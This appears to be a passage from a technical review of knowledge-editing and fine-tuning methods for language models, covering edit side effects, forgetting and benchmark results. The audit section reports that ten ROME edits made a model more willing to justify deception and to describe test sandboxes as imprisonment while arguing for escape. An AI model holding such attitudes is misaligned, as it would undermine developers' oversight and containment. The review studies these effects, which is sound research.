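
Liu and colleagues measured the change in the stored keys' values over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. Under AlphaEdit, the change kept growing and was often larger than under MEMIT.

The projection P does very little in practice. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that only a few dozen directions in the layer they examined in Llama-3-8B had singular values above AlphaEdit's threshold. P removes those directions and keeps thousands of others, so it is almost the identity matrix. Switching it off hardly changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity over the useful range of λ.

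Changing λ had a much larger effect. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. With a reasonable λ, the scores were good. Without P, AlphaEdit's objective is just the error on the new facts, plus the disturbance to earlier edits, plus λ times the ordinary squared length of the weight change Δ. So AlphaEdit, though designed to protect stored facts exactly, works mostly by limiting the length of Δ, which is about the crudest measure available. But this limit covers every key, including those missing from the sample, because the value at any key k changes by at most the length of Δ times the length of k.

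Yang and colleagues also tried a lower threshold, which made P remove more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. Part of the new fact's key lies along the directions that stored facts use, so removing them makes the new fact harder to write.

### Reproducing AlphaEdit

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the official code on the three models from the original paper. With 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, all three scores were within about a percentage point of the published ones. They then continued to 10,000 edits.

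| Model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-J | 0 | 15.7% | 18.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-J | 2,000 | 99.8% | 96.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 48.3% | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 97.8% | 89.7% | 62.2% |

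Even at 2,000 edits, where the method works as published, editing lowers Llama's specificity by 20 points. At 5,000 edits, both models score like broken ones.

The recovery by 10,000 edits is odd, especially for GPT-J, since another 5,000 edits should not repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the 5,000-edit figure for GPT-J is the wrong one, because AlphaEdit still had 96% efficacy at that point in their test, by the stricter measure. The decline on Llama looks real, because its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and AlphaEdit also failed on Llama by 5,000 edits in Liu and colleagues' test.

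The results on newer models were mixed. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B had an efficacy of 99.8% and lost only four points of specificity, while Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B had efficacies of 49% and 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the low scores are due to the models' architecture. Gemma-2, for example, rescales the output of the feed-forward part before adding it to the activation, and AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for this. Their explanation is less convincing for Phi-3, because the unedited model already scored between 45% and 54% on all three measures. It should know many of these facts, so the problem may be in the evaluation.

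They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when efficacy was near 100%. A fault in the text-generation code partly caused this, but replacing that code did not solve the problem for edited models. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity would not detect this damage because they only compare the probabilities of given answers.

### Protecting earlier edits

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, keeps AlphaEdit's projection P but restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing stored keys. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes P every 1,000 edits.

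Protecting earlier edits helps the model remember them and also preserves its general abilities. If several edits have overlapping keys, separate updates tend to push the weights in the same directions, and the changes accumulate. Adding the old keys to the cost matrix penalizes changes in those directions, so each new update mostly avoids them. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes the accumulated weight change smaller, provided that the edits don't pull against each other. In one of their tests on Llama-3-8B, 2,000 edits without this protection reduced efficacy to zero and the MMLU score to 10%. With it, efficacy was 95.6% and the MMLU score was 59.8%.

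The next table shows efficacy, generalisation and specificity, in that order, for single edits to Llama-3-8B made one after another. All three methods protect earlier edits. The scores use the stricter measure, on which the unedited model has a specificity of about 22%.

| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3, 61.0, 21.5 | 87.1, 65.4, 14.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
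| AlphaEdit | 97.3, 71.5, 19.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8, 70.4, 19.0 | 89.0, 62.4, 15.1 | 73.2, 57.4, 10.2 |

When MEMIT also protects earlier edits, it keeps working for more edits than AlphaEdit on Llama and Qwen3-4B, but AlphaEdit did better on GPT-J. BetaEdit is the only one of the three that still works on Llama after 10,000 edits, though by then it has lost about half of its original specificity. It needs both of its additions to do this, since removing either one reduced efficacy to zero.

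This protection depends on different edits having different keys. When Liu and colleagues took the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the subject, the models broke down by 2,000 edits with or without protection. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys are similar. Several edits to the same subject should cause a similar problem, but CounterFact hardly tests this because almost every edit has its own subject.

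### Penalising the weights that matter

ROME and MEMIT count a change in a layer's output as equally bad in every coordinate, whether or not the later layers are sensitive to it. Yang and colleagues replace the penalty on stored keys with

> λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ estimates how strongly the weight in row i and column j affects the model's predictions. It is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, computed on 1,000 MMLU questions. These numbers approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information, so the penalty approximates the KL divergence that the edit causes. Using only the diagonal keeps the calculation manageable but ignores how changes to different weights reinforce or cancel each other.

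Yang and colleagues compared this method, FisherEdit, with AlphaEdit on about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows AlphaEdit's results with whichever of four values of λ gave it the best average score.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
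| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AlphaEdit | 99.6% | 76.6% | 73.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | FisherEdit | 99.4% | 79.5% | 73.3% |

The Fisher weights are meant to protect other facts, but specificity improves by less than one percentage point on every model. Generalisation improves more clearly, on Qwen and Olmo. When Yang and colleagues repeated the Llama test with three random orders of the edits, without tuning AlphaEdit, the specificities were 73.9% and 73.8%.

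An ablation suggests a bigger benefit from the Fisher weights, but it ran each version only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Giving every weight the same penalty lowered specificity on Llama from 75.7% to 72.2%, and shuffling the edits alone lowered FisherEdit's specificity to 73.9%. FisherEdit is faster to prepare, taking 18 minutes compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit.

### Preserving the predictions directly

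*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) fine-tunes one feed-forward matrix instead of using a formula to compute the weight change. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer without controlling which other tokens lose probability, and it keeps raising that probability even when it is already very high.

KLOD's training objective has three parts. The first raises the probability of each token of the new answer until it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85. The second penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens, measured by off-target KL as in the FishBack tests. The third penalises any change in predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

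KLOD was tested on 3,000 CounterFact edits. Specificity here is the share of tokens on unrelated prompts for which the edited and original models make the same prediction, so an unedited model scores 100%.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
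| Llama-3-8B | KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.6% | 55.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KLOD | 99.6% | 68.1% | 29.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix learns the new facts but changes almost every unrelated prediction. KLOD preserves far more of these predictions, but still changes over half on Llama and about 70% on Qwen. Both fine-tuning methods train on all 3,000 facts together over several passes, so the test doesn't measure how well they would work when corrections arrive one at a time.

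Most of the improvement comes from the KL terms. On Llama, the probability threshold alone gave a specificity of 2.0%, and removing only the penalty on the other tokens gave 9.2%. The penalties use only the edit prompts, but they also reduce changes on unrelated prompts, where the KL divergence at the answer was 1.1 with KLOD and 10.1 with ordinary fine-tuning.

On zsRE, Llama's specificity was 86% with KLOD and 51% with ordinary fine-tuning. With 150,000 zsRE edits, KLOD still had about 90% efficacy and about 60% specificity.

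The threshold controls how far an edit spreads. On the CounterFact test, raising it from 0.85 to almost 1 increased Llama's generalisation from 47% to 62% but reduced its specificity from 45% to 19%.

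## What fact edits change besides the fact

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about Lionel Messi's football club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The model's answers about which league he plays in, and probably which country he lives in, should then change too, but its answer about his date of birth should not. The CounterFact scores don't measure any of this, because their questions about other facts are about other subjects.

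### Facts that should follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues call the implied changes *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark has about 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts at most two links away from the edited subject or its new object. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Correct result after the edit |
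|---|---|
| Logic | Carminowe also has Prince as a sibling |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new brother too |
| Other answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Other properties | Prince's mother is the same |

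Three editors, tested on five language models, usually wrote the new fact successfully but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known subjects produced more errors of logic. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results but also missed many implied facts.

Newer editors have the same problem. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason step by step, let it answer freely and had another model judge the answers. After a single edit with ROME, it correctly answered 18% of questions about facts that the edit implied, compared with 9% after an edit with AlphaEdit. A system that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt reached 42%. The edited model sometimes began with the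 new answer and then reasoned its way back to the old one, or made up an explanation to reconcile the two.

This is partly because of what the editing methods minimise. ROME's objective has no term for implied facts. If a fact that should follow from the edit has its own key, the objective penalises any change in that key's value.

### The smallest change in belief

An editing objective could include the facts that an edit implies if someone could list them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often nobody can, because knowledge editing faces the same unsolved problem as philosophical theories of *belief revision*, which describe how a rational person should absorb new information. In the classical theory, someone who learns a fact that contradicts their beliefs should give up the ones with the least explanatory power and informational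 value. Philosophers have proposed many ways to make this precise but have not agreed on one.

Suppose a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Either Obama is Canadian, Trudeau is American, or both are from a third country. The first two options each change one nationality, so counting changed facts doesn't decide between them. Counting consequences doesn't obviously help either, since Obama's presidency would be puzzling if he were Canadian, and so would Trudeau's time as prime minister if he were American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but that requires deciding what makes two worlds similar. This is the problem of choosing D again, with beliefs in place of weights. "The smallest change" has no definite meaning until the designer of an editing method says which beliefs to give up first.

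Edits also lack context. The edit "The Space Needle is in London" might mean that someone moved the tower or that the old records were wrong. The tower was in Seattle in 1962 if it was moved later, but not if the records were wrong. Even with full context, two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their other beliefs differ. A surprising answer from an edited model may therefore be a mistake, or it may follow from something else the model has learned.

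To measure whether edits change related facts correctly, Hase and colleagues generated noisy sentences from the facts in Wikidata, trained a language model on them from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these correct values. This method doesn't provide correct values for models trained on ordinary text.

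The argument does not apply to many easy cases. No theory of belief revision would justify describing American actors as Albanian dissidents after an edit to a theatre director's place of death.

### An audit of ten edits

Pope and colleagues found nearly the same thing when they used ROME to make ten successive edits to Llama-3-8B, with questions from zsRE. One edit had the theatre director Abel Seyler living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. Another put Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan, and a third moved the death of Thomas Farnaby, a 17th-century schoolmaster, to 1815.

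The edits worked by the usual measures. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36% to 98%, and was the same on rephrased versions. Accuracy on neighbouring facts averaged 80% after editing. Accuracy on questions one step away from the edited facts went from 57% to 59%, rising for two edits and falling for three.

They then ran the open-ended comparison described at the start of the report, in which one language model proposes a difference between the two models' answers and another tests it blind on held-out prompts. The prompts came from three collections. Persona contains questions about whether the model would make various statements, covering 135 traits and attitudes. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For comparison, they also audited two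 models that other developers had fine-tuned. The table shows how many proposed differences the blind test confirmed, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Answers judged per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37 | 13 | 200 |
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 | 120 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 400 |

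The most noticeable difference was in subject matter. Given the start of a sentence about an entertainer, the original model usually listed film and television roles. The edited model often described a political exile, a prisoner or an assassination victim, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. Other answers turned to human rights in Belarus, though none of the ten edits concerns Belarus.

The edited model also answered personal questions in the style of a psychological test, with diagnoses and rating scales. Pope and colleagues suspect that the question format of the edits caused this. The model's ethical stance also shifted, as it more often endorsed using every available resource to change the world and was more likely to justify deception. When asked about sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI systems, it more often described them as imprisonment and argued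 for escape.

A yes-or-no test would have missed nearly all of this, because the probability of agreeing with a statement changed by only about 0.015 on average across the 135 traits. Agreement with statements about wanting to escape a sandbox even fell by 0.011.

The evidence for the change of subject is much stronger than the evidence for the ethical shift. The strength of a confirmed difference is the chance that the judge correctly ranks a random pair of answers, one from each model, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.88 for the entertainers but only 0.58 to 0.60 for the ethical examples, where the judge could barely tell the models apart. A proposal also usually combines several differences, and confirming that the whole description separates the models doesn't show that each part is true.

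The counts also depend on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated the test with two other judge models and confirmed averages of 14 and 17 differences per prompt collection for the edited model, compared with 29 using the original judge. The Persona count varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.

### Distillation and unlearning

The distilled model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. This training is a far broader intervention, and it changed the answers to most Persona prompts. The distilled model kept to the question, described itself as an AI, supported human oversight and rejected harm more consistently. The original often digressed into anecdotes and sometimes endorsed secrecy or deception. The training was meant to teach reasoning, so the apparent improvement in values was a side effect.

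Here some yes-or-no scores did change. The probability of agreeing with anti-LGBTQ statements fell by 0.32. But the narcissism score changed by only 0.04, even though the judge could distinguish the two models' answers about narcissism with a strength of 0.90.

The unlearned model was Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The audit confirmed no changes on Persona and almost none on TruthfulQA. On BOLD, the model left more blanks, gave vaguer descriptions and made more factual errors, none of which involved Harry Potter. The effects were mild, with a maximum strength of 0.64, but an audit without BOLD would have missed them.

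The judge rated more answers for the edited model than for the distilled one, which made smaller differences detectable. The table therefore doesn't show that ten edits changed BOLD answers more than distillation did. The low counts for unlearning are more informative, because that test was the most sensitive of the three.

The editing results come from one set of ten edits, made to one model with one editor. A different ten edits would presumably cause drift towards different subjects. It is unknown whether they would also shift the model's ethics, but this would be cheap to test, since the audit costs about ten cents per proposed difference.

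### Thousands of edits

Other facts about the edited subject are at particular risk, because locate-then-edit methods use a key that identifies the subject. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, using Llama-2-7B and edits from zsRE. After an edit to an actress's mother tongue, for example, they would ask the model for her year of birth. In the table, "kept" is the share of such answers that stayed the same, and "learned" is the share of edits for which the model gave the new answer.

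| Number of edits | MEMIT: learned | MEMIT: kept | AlphaEdit: learned | AlphaEdit: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 53% | 98% | 74% |
| 100 | 93% | 30% | 98% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 27% | 94% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 17% | 12% | 2% |

A single MEMIT edit changed almost half of the other answers about its subject. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit still did very well on the new facts, but it had changed about two thirds of the answers it should have left alone. After thousands of edits, both methods had also made the model substantially worse at school mathematics, sentiment classification and judging whether one statement follows from another. The paper's own editor, which replaces the subject's activation and leaves the weights unchanged, kept 74% of the other answers after 10,000 edits, but it had an advantage because its training included questions of the same kind as this test.

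General abilities can collapse much earlier. When Ren and colleagues tested their reasoning model on mathematics, average accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points after ten ROME edits but was close to zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, 100 edits barely reduced accuracy.

Edits that leave reasoning intact can still damage a model's factual knowledge. The next table shows results on zsRE after a sequence of edits to the same reasoning model. The baseline for the unrelated questions is the unedited model's accuracy, which is only 15.5%.

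| Method | New fact | Implied facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3% | 4% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 8% | 8% |
| New facts in the prompt | 90% | 45% | 15.5% |

A model edited with AlphaEdit keeps its mathematical ability but loses about half of its correct answers to unrelated questions. Putting the facts in the prompt does better on every measure in the table. However, it adds time to each query, whereas an edited model runs as fast as the original.

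### A possible reason for the damage

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation for why small edits do so much harm. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves an activation by c along some direction, they measure the effect relative to the usual variation there:

> relative change = |c| / (σ / √n),

where n is the number of sampled activations and σ is the singular value for that direction, so that σ/√n is the typical size of an activation along it. Suppose the typical size is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A shift of 0.1 in both directions changes the first by 1% and the second by ten times its usual size. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that they measured, the largest singular value was between 4 million and 128 million times the smallest.

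Distortion can also accumulate across edits. If each of T edits pushes a weak direction the same way, the total distortion is T times that of one edit. This is the worst case, since pushes in random directions would partly cancel, and the total would grow roughly with the square root of T. Ren and colleagues also find that the weak directions shift quickly as edits accumulate, so the calculation holds only for short sequences of edits.

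The mathematics is sound but doesn't establish that the distortion matters. Later layers may ignore a direction in which activations barely vary, in which case even a large relative change there wouldn't affect the predictions. Relative change doesn't account for this, as the Fisher information would. Ren and colleagues accept that a large relative change is only a risk, and look for a link to behaviour. For ROME and MEMIT, larger distortions were associated with worse scores on unrelated facts (rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.73), but for AlphaEdit the correlation was 0.03. Distortion and damage both tend to grow as edits accumulate, so even the strong correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other.

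### Which correct facts are most easily corrupted

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found that models taught false facts lost popular facts they had answered correctly more often than obscure ones, even though models find obscure facts harder to learn. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, and counted a fact as popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. They then taught four models false facts such as "the capital of France is Lyon", using fine-tuning with a small set of added weights rather than a method like ROME, and checked previously correct answers between one and five links away.

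In all four models, popular facts were more likely to go from right to wrong. Updating a popular fact also generally did more damage to other facts, although this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Confusion between similar names explains little of the damage. When two names were nearly identical, 64% of correct answers became wrong, compared with about 35% for dissimilar names, but nearly identical pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

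One paper describes the damage as errors spreading through connected facts, but some of its numbers look more like general damage. On Qwen3.5-9B, 80% of correct answers flipped two links away from the updated fact, and 75% still flipped five links away. In another test, models learned 100 false facts and then answered questions that shared no entities with those facts. The "no anchors" column shows the percentage of correct answers that flipped.

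| Model and source of updates | No anchors | Random | Rare | Similar | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, CounterFact | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B, CounterFact | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MQuAKE | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B, MQuAKE | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

If nine in ten unrelated answers go wrong, the updates have damaged far more than the model's knowledge of related facts. Some answers may have been marked wrong because their format changed, since an answer had to match the expected wording or a known alias to count as correct.

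The other columns show tests of a remedy, a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on 100 "anchor" questions close to the old ones while it learns the new facts. The columns differ only in how Zhang and colleagues chose the anchors. Popular facts were the best anchors in all four rows. With random anchors, Gemma's flip rate on MQuAKE nearly quadrupled, so badly chosen anchors can be worse than none.

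This is consistent with the earlier result that ROME protects facts with unusual keys the least, because popularity here depends on a fact's answer, not its key. The two studies also changed the weights in different ways.

### Editing out memorised text

An edit can also stop a model from reciting a passage it has memorised. This involves no new fact, and the words to suppress are often common ones that the model needs elsewhere. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edit single neurons in the model's feed-forward parts. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the activation, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Switching a neuron off would remove everything it contributes, so they change its output vector instead.

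Let U be the matrix with one row per token that turns the final activation into scores, u the row for the token to suppress, and δ the desired change in that token's score. The method picks the change d in the output vector that minimises

> |Ud − δe|²,

where e is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. In other words, it asks for one score to change and every other score to stay the same. The solution is d = δ(U′U)⁻¹u, which changes the chosen score by cδ, with c = u′(U′U)⁻¹u.

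The fraction c lies between 0 and 1. It is usually below 1 because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has coordinates, so the scores cannot all move independently. The squared changes in the other tokens' scores add up to c(1 − c)δ², compared with c²δ² for the chosen token. At c = 0.2, the first quantity is four times the second, even though this is the best available edit by the method's own measure.

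The value of c also affects whether the edit works. Hakimi and colleagues try to turn the neuron's support for the token into opposition 20 times as strong. The edit actually multiplies the support by 1 − 21c, so the support turns negative only if c is above 1/21. In a test that edited one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a typical c of at least 0.2. The full method therefore chooses positions where it predicts the most suppression relative to the size of the weight change.

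They tested the editor on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite, and counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts came close to reproducing it. They looked for side effects in other contexts that call for the same tokens, in next-token predictions on random text, and in general performance on Wikipedia text and standard tasks. REVS, an earlier editor, changes about 376 output vectors per passage.

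| | 5 changes per passage | 20 changes per passage | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages still recoverable | 24% | 2% | 32% |
| Damage in contexts with the same tokens | 19% | 53% | 4% |
| Rise in perplexity after 100 passages | 53 | 255 | 2 |
| Change in factual question answering after 100 passages | −15 points | −16 points | −1 point |

The first two rows come from editing each passage separately and restoring the model in between. These separate edits had little effect on random text, and with five changes per passage, task scores moved by less than 0.4 points. Only the test on the same tokens showed much damage. The new method changes about 75 times fewer vectors than REVS but does almost five times as much damage in that test, so the number of changes doesn't reliably predict their side effects. Its advantage in suppression also didn't hold on three other models, where REVS left fewer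 passages recoverable.

The last two rows come from editing 100 passages in succession in a model whose perplexity started at 16.6. With five changes per passage, perplexity had risen by only 1.3 after 50 passages, so most of the increase came during the last 50. When Hakimi and colleagues edited the same 100 passages in three different orders, the rise in perplexity ranged from 1.5 to 108.

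## Fine-tuning that stays close to the original model

A knowledge editor computes a weight change for a known fact. No comparable formula exists for a skill such as solving chemistry problems, so developers teach skills by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the training data contain example answers from people or another model, and each step makes those answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and each step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In both methods, the training objective normally covers only the new task, so earlier abilities can get worse.

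### Four ways to limit the change

The simplest restriction is to train some of the weights and freeze the rest. This treats a change as small if it alters few weights, however much those weights matter. For example, when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer, they still damaged the model's knowledge of facts about similar subjects.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the product has rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. LoRA restricts the change to 16 directions but doesn't limit its size.

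Elastic weight consolidation lets every weight change but penalises changes to important weights more. It adds

> ½ λ Σ Fₖ (θₖ − θₖ⁰)²

to the training loss. Here θₖ⁰ is the old value of weight k, and Fₖ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information for that weight, computed on earlier tasks. Like the Fisher penalty in fact editing, this approximates a KL divergence, in this case the change in predictions on the earlier tasks. When Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, tracked real reinforcement-learning runs, the weights left the region where the approximation is reliable within about 120 steps.

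A KL penalty measures the change in predictions directly, usually on prompts from the new task. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best model under reinforcement learning gives each answer

> new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one rises by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. A penalty of this strength hardly limits how accurate the model can become, and mainly preserves the relative probabilities of different correct answers.

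*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) compared some of these restrictions by training models on 5,000 invented news articles. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the articles and on three skills it had before this training.

| Method | News | Instructions | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
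| Original model | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| DiSC | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with a different learning rate (the size of each training step) did slightly better than LoRA in every column, so LoRA's apparent protection of earlier skills on this model may come mostly from learning less. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, however, LoRA reached 45.0% on the news questions, compared with 38.5% for the more conservative ordinary fine-tuning, with a similar loss of earlier skills.

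DiSC, the researchers' own method, trains a copy of the model on the original model's probabilities instead of an article's exact words. A frozen copy of the original model reads the start of the article and predicts the next sentence. The trained copy learns to make the same predictions without having read the start.

Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to skills that developers had added after the initial training on large amounts of text. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from this later training and the loss from fine-tuning was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

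### Less forgetting at equal skill

A model that has learned less of a new task has usually forgotten less too, so a fair comparison of training methods needs models with equal skill on the new task. For RL's Razor, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. They taught Qwen2.5-3B to solve mathematics problems, answer science questions and use software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used only a reward for success, with no KL penalty. The supervised examples for mathematics and science were correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

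Scores on earlier tasks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved skill on the new task, but they fell under supervised training, most steeply for mathematics. Supervised training on the science questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

To look for the cause, the researchers built a toy task they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could get the label 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the task had many equally good solutions. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, while supervised fine-tuning used labels chosen arbitrarily from the correct ones. In one version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit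 had the label 1.

They then tested how well different measures of change predicted forgetting, fitting a quadratic curve for each. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new ‖ old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
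| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Euclidean change in activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Runs with either training method and either of two sets of arbitrary labels fell on the same KL curve. In the language models, KL(old ‖ new) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The toy data include checkpoints from the middle of training, and any quantity that grows during training will predict forgetting to some extent. KL's lead over the other measures is therefore more informative than its R² of 0.96 on the toy data.

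The Fisher-weighted measure's low score is surprising because it approximates the KL divergence on the old task, which should be more closely related to forgetting than anything measured on the new task. The weights may have moved too far for the approximation to hold.

Sparsity did not explain the results either. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the trained models performed the same but their weight changes were no longer sparse. All the methods produced full-rank changes, so rank did not distinguish them.

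### Why a model's own samples favour nearby solutions

Suppose the old network is given an even digit and assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to the labels 4, 8 and 0. The remaining 0.50 is on odd labels, which are wrong. If we sample labels from this network and keep only the correct ones, we get 4, 8 and 0 in the proportions 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

No other way of being always correct is closer to the old network. Let p be the old distribution, p(S) its total probability of a correct answer, and p_S the distribution of its correct answers alone. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

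> KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) + log( 1 / p(S) ).

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p_S. In the example, the minimum is log 2, or 0.69. A network that always outputs 0 is just as accurate, but its divergence is log 20, or 3.00.

Each step of reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model and, in the simplest version, moves the model towards the correct ones. Answers that were already likely appear more often, so they get more reinforcement. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the nearest fully correct model, but the proof requires a family of models with a geometry that neural networks generally lack. "Nearest" in the proof also means the smallest KL(new ‖ old), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new).

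If closeness is what matters, supervised training with the right labels should work as well as reinforcement learning. In the toy task, the researchers could compute the correct distribution closest to the original model's for each picture and draw training labels from it. Networks trained on these "oracle" labels forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. The labels specify the nearest solution directly, whereas reinforcement learning only tends towards it. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers deliberately changed how close the target was and forgetting changed with it. They also trained a network on the answers of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it showed the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

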